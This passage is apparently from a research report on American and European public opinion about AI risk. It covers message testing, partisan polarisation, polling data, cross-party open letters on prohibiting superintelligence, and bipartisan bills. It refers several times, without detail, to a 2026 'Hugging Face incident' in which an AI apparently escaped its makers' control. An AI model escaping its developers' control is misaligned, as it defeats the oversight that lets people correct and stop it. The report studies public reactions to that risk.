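|---|---|---|
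| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must use moral judgment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man and serves a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will speed up science and improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | America must cut red tape so that its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Because the survey hid the speakers' names, Leo's 60% can't be due to his authority or to Catholics' loyalty, but the survey also can't be used to predict how people would respond if a campaigner quoted him by name. The quotations differ in strength as well as outlook. Leo asked developers to "cultivate moral discernment", which hardly anyone would oppose, while Hawley made a serious accusation. Neither mentioned a catastrophe, and agreement with a quotation doesn't show that it persuaded anyone.

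The institute has campaigned against preemption, but Toscano and Stone tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents accused them of favouring the industry. Their survey also includes a randomised experiment, which gives better evidence than the quotations. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one position on AI, then said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

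Supporting liability for AI companies over harm to children helped candidates of both parties, so that position would not need tailoring. But Republican voters in the most strongly Republican states turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption, while those in Democratic states favoured such candidates. A states' rights message may therefore help in Louisiana but have no effect or backfire among Republicans in California. The experiment measured what people said they would do, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the reported vote changes with caution.

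### One script for liberals and conservatives

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, tried to find an argument for AI safety rules that would work with both conservatives and liberals. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants took dial tests, turning a dial as they listened to show how they felt about what they were hearing.

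Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script with four steps:

1. It begins with problems people already see, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
2. It tells the story of the Hugging Face incident.
3. It warns of worse to come: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI that threatens humanity on its own.
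4. It proposes specific rules, including government testing, reports of serious incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports.

The original script did not include the second step. In the July round, Engagious told participants that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Liberal participants therefore seem to have been more willing than conservatives to believe executives' warnings, which some left-wing writers dismiss as marketing.

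For the August round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that what had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real to both conservatives and liberals. The incident worked on both groups, whereas the executives' warnings had worked on only one, so the campaign could use the incident for everyone. The result agrees with the British finding that facts persuade better than special ways of arguing.

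However, the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which led people to mention films such as *The Terminator*. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. Focus groups are small, participants influence one another, and those who agree to attend aren't a random sample of liberals or conservatives. Engagious wrote the opposing script too, so participants' poor opinion of it may reflect the writing more than the case for AI.

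The two sides still had different worries about the remedies. Conservatives accepted the rules grudgingly, while some liberals expected companies to ignore them or officials to enforce them badly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. A speaker might therefore tell everyone the same story but prepare different answers for each side's questions afterwards.

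Participants in the first round supported the proposed rules whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so a campaigner who wants only those rules may not need to persuade anyone about extinction. A campaigner who wants to halt the development of superintelligence probably does, because rules requiring testing and incident reports still let companies build it.

### Existential risk after the events of 2026

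The Seismic test took place before most of the events that now make the danger easier to imagine. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, according to AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a voter survey by an AI policy research group. The Hugging Face incident followed in the summer, and in September the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown.

These events weaken one explanation in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* for why existential risk scored low, which is that people can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. The researchers anticipated the objection that the 1983 film *The Day After* made nuclear war a powerful public issue. They replied that viewers already knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. By the same reasoning, a real case of an AI escaping its makers' control should make warnings about an AI takeover more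 effective. The comparison is limited because nobody died in the Hugging Face incident.

Belief in the danger may have changed less than the news suggests. The paper cites several polls from before the incident in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In POLITICO's September 2026 poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the results don't suggest a sudden shift in opinion. In March 2026, between the Seismic test and the incident, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 57% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, yet 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% were pessimistic.

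A direct warning can change some people's estimates of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public talk and discussion at Harvard raised its median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint from 50% to 70%. People who had known the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But the study had no comparison group, and its audience, which chose to attend and started at 50%, was unlike the general public. An hour or so of argument also changes estimates more than a sentence in a survey can.

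The October 2025 ranking is therefore weak evidence about what a warning would do now. Messages about jobs and children may still appeal to more people, since news about AI has made those worries more pressing too. The claim that the public can't be reached on existential risk looks out of date, at least when the speaker can point to a real event. But the incident shocked people in August partly because it was new to them, so its effect may shrink once everyone has heard about it.

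In a new test, researchers could randomly assign liberals and conservatives to see a message about jobs, one about the incident, one about extinction that doesn't mention the incident, or no message. They would measure belief in the danger and support for laws immediately and again some weeks later. They could then use the results to choose the best message for each group and the best one overall, and compare the two approaches on new people.

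That last comparison needs a very large sample. In the invented example, tailoring changes only what group B hears and adds one point. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 9,800 members of group B per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Also asking people's opinions before they hear the message could cut that number to about 2,500, if those earlier opinions explained three quarters of the variation. A campaign that can survey only a thousand people would do better to use the survey to look for a stronger single message.

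## Whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

A message that persuades Republicans today could stop working if Republican leaders come to see fear of AI as a Democratic position. Political scientists use the term "partisan sorting" for positions on an issue coming to line up with party membership. Sorting would give campaigners more reason to write separate messages for each party. It would also make those messages harder to write, since each would have to compete with what the voters' own leaders were saying.

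### Party cues and arguments

Partisan sorting usually starts when a president or senator takes a visible side. Journalists repeat the position, and voters who like that politician adopt it. Researchers use the term "party cue" for information about where a party or its leaders stand. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow the news closely change first, because others haven't yet heard what their side thinks.

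A gap between the parties in polls can also grow because people change parties and keep their opinions. Gabriel Lenz compared the two explanations in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated interviews with the same voters. He found that people more often adopted the policy positions of a politician they already preferred than switched to one who shared their views.

In a 2003 experiment, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge a welfare policy that was either very generous or very strict. Without a party cue, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they followed their party, and the policy's content hardly mattered. But the students knew little else about the policy. In a 2011 study, John Bullock gave people much more detail about a proposed change to health care, and the content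 influenced them at least as much as party cues did.

Because Donald Trump often changed positions, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) could tell some Republicans that he held a liberal position on an issue and others that he held a conservative one. Republicans shifted their views towards whichever position they were told he held, so they can't simply have been following their ideology.

In the most useful experiment for campaigners, published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested 48 messages on 24 issues with about 4,500 American partisans, and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. These cues often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive with an opposing cue as without one, contrary to what identity-protective cognition would predict. In a hypothetical case where a warning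 about AI raises Republicans' support for a law by 4 points and Trump's opposition lowers it by 6, support among Republicans who hear both falls by 2 points, instead of the 6 it would have fallen without the warning.

### The climate precedent

Climate change is the standard example of an issue on which American opinion came to divide by party. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, and the Senate approved it. As late as July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any new treaty that exempted developing countries from emissions limits.

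That autumn President Bill Clinton campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, which did spare them. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign and found that strong Democrats had moved towards Clinton's view and strong Republicans had not, so the gap between the parties grew while average opinion hardly changed. In Gallup polls in 1998, just under half of each party said global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about two fifths of Republicans. Most of the gap therefore came from Democrats becoming more convinced.

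Researchers disagree about why Republicans didn't follow. Many blame a campaign of doubt funded by fossil-fuel companies. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021) found that climate news had quoted Democratic politicians more often than Republican ones, and concluded that Republican voters were reacting against Democrats more than following their own leaders. Their evidence mostly shows which changes came first, so it can't rule out other causes. If they are right, Bernie Sanders could make AI risk a partisan issue even if no Republican leader opposed him.

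A sympathetic Republican leader may not prevent this either. John McCain ran for president in 2008 promising to limit carbon emissions, and the partisan gap on climate kept growing. But AI differs from climate in that its industry funds candidates in both parties and the heads of its largest companies have warned of catastrophe.

### Four triggers of a party split

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that four things can polarize a new issue: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which established policy field the issue ends up in. Their evidence comes from a survey of state legislators and from four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

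The survey, from late 2021 and early 2022, covered 129 legislators in 44 states. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something that would be easy to deal with. The parties disagreed more about regulation, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to looser oversight. The gap also depended on how AI was used. For police use, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits, while for self-driving cars the parties were only three points apart. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted replied, and about 43 of those who did were Democrats, so small differences mean little.

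The Idaho law concerned software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor and his allies first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents in the legislature denied that the bias existed, so supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its evidence. They dropped a requirement to prove that the software was free from bias but kept a requirement to make its workings public, and the bill passed unanimously.

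In Illinois, by contrast, votes on AI hiring rules became more partisan. In 2019 both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants if AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats may have accepted a weak rule as a first step and Republicans to avoid a stronger one.

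Two Colorado laws illustrate how Republican support for AI regulation can vary. In 2021, a law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations had opposed it, twelve civil-rights, consumer and similar groups had supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, some Republicans voted for a law restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and six academics testified in favour. Because the laws differed in their problem, tools, witnesses and field, it is impossible to tell which difference led some Republicans to vote for the second.

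The researchers studied only bills that passed, and none of these laws dealt with catastrophic risk, but their framework still suggests some predictions about it. Losing control of AI is a new problem that neither party has traditionally owned, which should help keep it bipartisan. Warnings that tie it to racial bias, immigration or climate should make it more partisan, because the parties already disagree on those issues. A new federal agency would be more divisive than a duty to report incidents. Companies have also become better organised since 2022, when a facial-recognition firm with little lobbying experience was one of only two witnesses against the Colorado law.

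### Polls that repeat a question

The best evidence on partisan sorting comes from Pew Research Center, which has repeatedly asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say so in 2021 and 2023. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the figures were 50% for Republicans and 51% for Democrats.

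Republicans and Democrats were moving in opposite directions before their levels of concern matched in 2025, though many commentators took the match as a sign of consensus. The share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited had fallen nine points since 2023, while the share of Democrats had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%. The two figures may have been equal in 2025 only because one was falling as the other rose. SSRS (2026) reports that the share among all Americans had hardly changed by June 2026, when it was 52%, but a steady total could hide a fall in one party and a rise in the other.

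Quinnipiac University asked several identical questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The table combines Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) with the Quinnipiac University Poll of the following spring:

| | Republicans, 2025 and 2026 | Democrats, 2025 and 2026 | Gap, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 57%, 59% | 83%, 88% | 26, 29 |
| Businesses aren't open enough about their use of AI | 69%, 67% | 81%, 84% | 12, 17 |
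| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 46%, 52% | 50%, 59% | 4, 7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 53%, 61% | 60%, 70% | 7, 9 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 51%, 61% | 65%, 78% | 14, 17 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 29%, 35% | 37%, 54% | 8, 19 |

The gap between the parties grew on all six questions. Each poll included only a few hundred people from each party, so a change in the gap has a margin of error of roughly ten points, and only the change in the last row is hard to attribute to chance. The six results also aren't independent, because they come from the same respondents. But Republicans became more negative on five of the six questions, which doesn't look like a party following a president who promotes AI, although their worry grew more slowly than Democrats' did.

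The March 2026 poll also shows that the partisan gap depends on which answers the pollster counts. Among Democrats, 49% were "very concerned" about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points.

### Worry, trust, companies and rules

Worry about AI, trust in the government to regulate it, dislike of AI companies, and support for a particular law are separate attitudes. They have changed in different ways, though news reports often treat them as one. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the government and in companies in 2024 and February 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, from February–March and June–July 2026, that asked whether the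 government had done enough to regulate AI.

| | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center, 2023 and 2025) | Republicans 59%, Democrats 46% | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, 2024 and 2026) | Republicans 70%, Democrats 54% | Republicans 61%, Democrats 74% |
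| Little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly (Pew Research Center, 2024 and 2026) | Republicans 60%, Democrats 59% | Republicans 53%, Democrats 65% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, spring and summer 2026) | Republicans 53%, Democrats 77% | Republicans 58%, Democrats 80% |

Confidence in the government changed the most. Republicans were 16 points more sceptical than Democrats in 2024 and 13 points less sceptical in 2026. The most likely reason is that Trump had replaced Biden as president, which has nothing to do with AI. Democrats still seem to have faith in regulation itself. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. If the presidency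 changed parties again, the gap in confidence would probably reverse again.

Opinion of AI companies has also begun to split by party. The parties were one point apart in 2024 and 12 points apart in 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, Democrats became much more likely to say that the people leading AI don't represent them. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans in the Axios Harris poll expected AI to hurt their careers and wages.

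Support for AI rules looks divided by party on some questions and united on others. The Annenberg gap was 24 points in the spring and 22 in the summer, with a margin of error of about seven points each time, so it probably didn't change. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* wrongly says that the party gap on AI regulation "shrinks to almost nothing", even though it quotes the 77% and 53% figures itself. But asking whether the government has done too little also prompts people to judge Trump. Some Republicans who answered "about the right amount" may have been defending him. The share giving that answer fell from 38% to 31% by the summer.

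The parties are much closer when a question proposes a rule and leaves out the government's record. In the Maryland survey from February 2026, they were four points apart on an international treaty. The September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. If Republicans are about 30% of adults, then even if every opponent was a Republican, at most about 30% of Republicans were opposed.

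AI looks bipartisan mainly when survey questions don't mention parties or politicians. In the spring, Annenberg's researchers asked whether Trump or Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled various issues better. ScienceBlog reports a party gap of 65 points on AI, the smallest for any issue in the survey but not far below the 75 points on immigration.

### The gap over speed

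The clearest sign of partisan sorting in 2026 comes from comparing two pollsters. YouGov, which surveys volunteers online, found at the end of May that 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's late September poll, Labow found that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought so. The gap was 5 points in the first poll and 22 in the second, mostly because the Republican figure was 12 points lower.

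Different wording could explain some of this. YouGov got 71% for the whole public from a similar question in early May and 65% three weeks later, so small changes can matter. The answer options also seem to have differed, since about 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of the three speeds, while hardly any of AP-NORC's did. But making undecided people choose can only raise the shares for the other answers, so it can't have lowered the Republican figure from 66% to 54%.

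The samples are a more likely source of error. AP-NORC recruits from randomly chosen households, and people who volunteer for online panels may differ from people recruited this way in ways that weighting doesn't correct. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a 17-point change in the gap, which has a margin of error of around ten points. So the parties probably moved apart over the summer, though perhaps by much less than 17 points. POLITICO's September poll found a smaller gap on danger than AP-NORC found on speed, which would make sense if Republicans were more opposed to a slowdown than doubtful of the risk.

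### The cues of 2026

Trump gave Republicans a reason to reject an AI slowdown. The heads of leading AI companies called for one in September, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that he objected because he feared China would gain an advantage. He also called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". AP-NORC began interviewing on September 24, so the timing is consistent with Republican voters following his lead.

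The timing also fits other explanations. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident came out in August, and an election campaign was under way. Neither AP-NORC nor YouGov randomly told some respondents what Trump thought, so their polls can't isolate his influence. Many Republicans may not have known his view, in which case they couldn't have been following it. The September survey for *Trump and AI* found many of them undecided about his handling of AI.

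Trump's next cue was different. On September 29, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). A Republican who follows Trump's lead could therefore oppose slowing AI down and still support commitments of this kind. Barber and Pope's experiment suggests that many would be comfortable holding both positions. The AP-NORC poll can't show whether the accord made any difference, because interviewing ended the day before the signing.

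Cues from the Democratic side have been less uniform, ranging from Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence to Josh Gottheimer's voluntary guidelines. Sanders can't have caused most of the rise in Democrats' worry, since three quarters of it had happened by 2023, when Biden was president and ChatGPT was new. Sanders's bills may still have led Republicans to associate strong AI rules with the left, as Merkley and Stecula's account of climate would predict.

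Opinion on data centres is the best evidence that voters don't just follow leaders. In the four months between two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% to 54%, even though Trump wants the industry to build quickly. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%, so the gap between the parties didn't widen. The parties probably moved together because people could see the buildings and their electricity bills for themselves. People have less to judge by when a danger hasn't yet hurt anyone, so they may rely more on politicians.

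Voters do not yet clearly trust one party over the other on AI. Labow reports that 23% of adults thought the Democrats would handle it better, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Fox News also found a close split among voters in April, with the Democrats ahead 51% to 46%. In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so Republicans may not want to defend his position for long.

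### The European comparison

European parties have said much less about catastrophic AI risk and have mostly worked together to regulate AI. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, after a Social Democrat and a liberal led the negotiations. In Britain, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and in its 2024 manifesto Labour promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models.

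If leaders' cues cause sorting, European voters should be less divided by party than Americans are. The limited evidence fits this. The *UK Compass* found similar views across demographic groups, and the seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that ideology didn't predict support for regulating AI. But neither followed party supporters over several years, as Pew has in the United States, so they can't show whether Europeans are starting to sort by party. Europe also has more parties, and a leader whose party wins a fifth of the vote can't divide a country the way an American president can.

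European agreement may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules to help businesses, which gives parties of the left and right something concrete to disagree about. The same happened with the Illinois law, where agreement on a general rule was followed by a dispute over its details.

### Tailored messages and sorting

No study appears to have measured whether tailored messages make an issue more or less partisan. Experiments on moral reframing compare what people think shortly after reading a text, so they can't show what happens to the parties when a campaign runs for years and politicians respond to it.

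A campaigner who cares about sorting needs to track the gap between the parties as well as average support. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a law, and the parties are the same size. One message for everyone adds 6 points among Democrats and 2 among Republicans, while separate messages add 4 points in each party. Both campaigns raise average support by 4 points, so they would look equal on a measure of persuasion alone. But the single message widens the gap from 10 points to 14, while the separate messages leave it at 10.

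Separate messages for conservatives and progressives could also divide the parties over AI risk. A warning for conservatives that compares AI to immigration, or one for progressives that blames billionaires, connects AI to a subject on which the parties already have positions. The reasoning of Jacobson and colleagues implies that new issues become partisan through such connections. A conservative messenger might make this division less likely by showing Republicans that the concern isn't only a Democratic one, but could do so with the same words that Democrats hear.

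The Idaho legislators dropped the argument that divided their colleagues and kept one that everybody could accept, rather than writing a separate argument for each party. This is only one law, and the bail industry, which stood to lose business to the software, helped write it. The compromise also weakened the law by removing the requirement to show that the software was unbiased. Campaigners who drop the divisive parts of a warning about AI could likewise win votes from both parties for a law that does little to prevent a catastrophe.

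## Coalitions and open letters that join left and right

Campaigners can also keep a demanding policy and ask people from opposing camps to sign the same text. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence. Its signatories included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. This is nearly the opposite of tailoring, since everyone reads the same words and only the messengers differ.

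A conservative who hears only Democrats worrying about AI may conclude that it is a Democratic concern. Bannon's signature is evidence that conservatives can share the concern and stay in good standing, and Rice's is evidence that Democrats can too. Together, the two names blur the party cue because readers can't tell from the list which party the position belongs to.

Signatures may also affect people who already agree. The stated aim of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Legislators who privately want a law may keep quiet because each thinks the others oppose it, and a public list of signatories can correct that mistake without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

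An experiment by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin supports this idea. Before the 2016 election, they offered Americans money to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration group. People were less willing to accept if others might find out, unless they had just learned that Trump was certain to win their state. The news had little effect on the choices people made in private.

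### The Statement on Superintelligence

The statement would lift its prohibition only after there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. It does not specify who would measure the scientists' agreement, or whether support from Americans alone would be enough. The institute has also defined the prohibited AI in two ways. Its web page describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release requires only "most" of them, so a law based on the release would apply sooner.

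*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, shows that signers disagreed about what they had signed. Max Tegmark said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it only required adequate safety measures. Dean Ball objected at the time that no government could turn such a vague statement into policy. He was largely right, but a more precise text would have lost signers. Bannon and Rice, for example, would probably not have agreed on which agency should enforce a ban.

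Signers of the open letter included Glenn Beck and Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signers included Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton headed the list of scientists. The Center for AI Safety called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

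The institute recruited the prominent signatories beforehand, then asked the public to sign online and share the link. The petition had more than 15,000 signatures by that evening, and its page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy run by the campaign group Ekō. These totals measure publicity better than persuasion, since people who already agreed had the most reason to sign.

Signing an open letter also commits people to little. In 2023 the institute asked AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. One of them, Elon Musk, later started an AI company, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn noted.

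Journalists paid more attention to who signed the statement than to its argument. Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (2025) and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) both put the prince first in their headlines. The conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA named technology founders first. In South Korea, Asia Business Daily ran the headline *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The unusual mix of names probably won the statement much of its coverage, but the institute couldn't control which names readers saw. A reader who noticed only "far-right figures" still got a party cue.

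### The declaration and campaigns of 2026

For its next statement, the institute brought the camps together at a hotel in New Orleans in early January 2026. The roughly 90 attendees included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, reports that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in.

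*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. The American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it, as did the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Conservatives can point to its defence of family and faith, progressives to its call for shared prosperity, and libertarians to its opposition to bailouts. This is a kind of tailoring, but every group receives the whole text and can see what the others asked for.

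The declaration repeats the October statement's call for a prohibition with one small change. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "can be done safely and controllably", rather than that it "will be". Showing that safe development was possible might satisfy the new wording, even if nobody trusted the companies to develop it safely.

According to AIChief's summary of Nguyen's article, 94% of attendees approved even the least popular principle. That is impressive for such a mixed group, but the institute had chosen the guests. Some endorsers also had doubts about the details. The Project Liberty Institute wrote that the provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration" before becoming policy.

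Left and right have found it harder to work together in one organisation than to sign the same letter. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that close to 75 New Yorkers, from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, came to a Humans First meeting in March. A month later the group became conservative-only. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that a joint organisation was a great idea in theory but "just wasn't going to work".

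Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September. Sanders said regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". Curi reports that he also called Trump's "ignorance" on AI "truly embarrassing" there. Any Trump supporter who heard both remarks received the kind of party cue the event was supposed to remove. Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American technology.

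### Experiments on unexpected endorsements

No published experiment appears to have tested either AI statement with and without its signers. The nearest evidence comes from other issues. In a 2022 study by Alexandra Flores and colleagues, about 13,000 people in seven countries judged pandemic policies from various sources. Policies from bipartisan coalitions won broader support than policies from one side's politicians, but so did policies from nonpartisan experts. Hinton and Bengio might therefore have won much of the same support without any politicians as co-signers.

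Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook (2014) tested how endorsements affected people's opinions of an American energy law. People relied less on party loyalty when they heard that some members of each party supported the law, but not when they heard that both parties did. The superintelligence statement has the first kind of support, since some members of each party back it but neither party has endorsed it.

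A message can also be more persuasive when the speaker goes against their own side. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs (2018) found that corrections of climate misinformation were most likely to persuade Americans when they came from Republicans. But climate was already a partisan issue, so a Republican's agreement was surprising, which may not be true for AI.

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) studied the surprise itself. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue that mattered to them, wrote down their position, and discussed it with a chatbot for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot one of four combinations of party (the participant's own or the other) and position (agreeing or disagreeing with the participant).

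Before and after the conversation, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party from 0 to 100. At the start they rated their own party 47.5 points higher on average. The table shows how that gap changed compared with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

| | Chatbot agreed | Chatbot disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot from own party | Comparison group | −3.1 points |
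| Chatbot from the other party | −5.3 points | −3.0 points |

An opponent who agreed mainly made people feel warmer towards the other party, while an ally who disagreed mainly made them feel colder towards their own. The agreeing opponent also made the parties' positions on the issue seem 9.6 points closer, and the disagreeing ally made them seem 4.6 points closer. The effect of an opponent who disagreed is doubtful, because it disappeared among participants who had correctly understood the chatbot's position. Kim and colleagues suspect that this effect came partly from the chatbot's instructions to stay polite.

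None of the conversations measurably moderated or hardened people's own positions. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, the only remaining difference was that people whose ally had disagreed still saw their own party as further from their views. Among Republicans, only conversations with an opponent who agreed had a significant effect on either measure of polarisation.

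These results are more encouraging for coalition-building than for persuasion. Bannon's signature might make conservatives seem friendlier for a while to Democrats who are worried about AI, since he is an opponent who agrees with them. But hearing from an ally who disagreed, as Bannon does with unworried Republicans, had no clear effect on Republicans. Participants had picked issues they cared about, though, so their views were probably firmer than most people's views on superintelligence. A chatbot playing a Republican also lacks Bannon's standing with his audience.

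A controversial name can also reduce support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Bannon's signature raises support for a ban by 5 points among the 30% of readers who trust him and lowers it by 3 points among the 50% who dislike him. The gain and the loss are each 1.5 points across all readers, so average support stays the same. The gap between the parties would still narrow, because most of the gain would come from Republicans and most of the loss from Democrats. Researchers could measure the real effects by showing people the same sentence with no names, with scientists only, with Bannon added, or with both Bannon and Rice.

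### Opinion before and after the statements

Much of the agreement existed already. In a poll the institute released alongside the October statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Tegmark's claim in the release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" is an exaggeration. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation.

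In the institute's March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The two polls used different wording and sampled different populations, so the five-point difference isn't evidence that the statement persuaded anyone.

The polls that Quinnipiac and Pew repeated before and after the October statement show no obvious effect. The parties moved further apart in Quinnipiac's poll, and overall concern hardly changed in Pew's. The parties might have moved even further apart without the statement.

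The institute's advertising campaign offers a better chance of an answer. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, says the campaign would spend up to $8 million and was running in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Researchers could compare changes in opinion in these states with changes in similar states, though all five had Senate elections in November, which brought other political advertising. No such comparison appears to be public.

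### From a sentence to a bill

Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the declaration, which includes a clause on prohibiting superintelligence. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September to ban superintelligence, Steinhauser praised them for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the bill would also create a new federal department and pause advanced AI, and the declaration includes neither measure.

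Members of Congress from both parties have agreed on narrower measures. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several, and *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides) announces another.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Three Republicans and three Democrats | Set national rules for the most advanced AI |
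| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have a federal programme assess and monitor AI systems |
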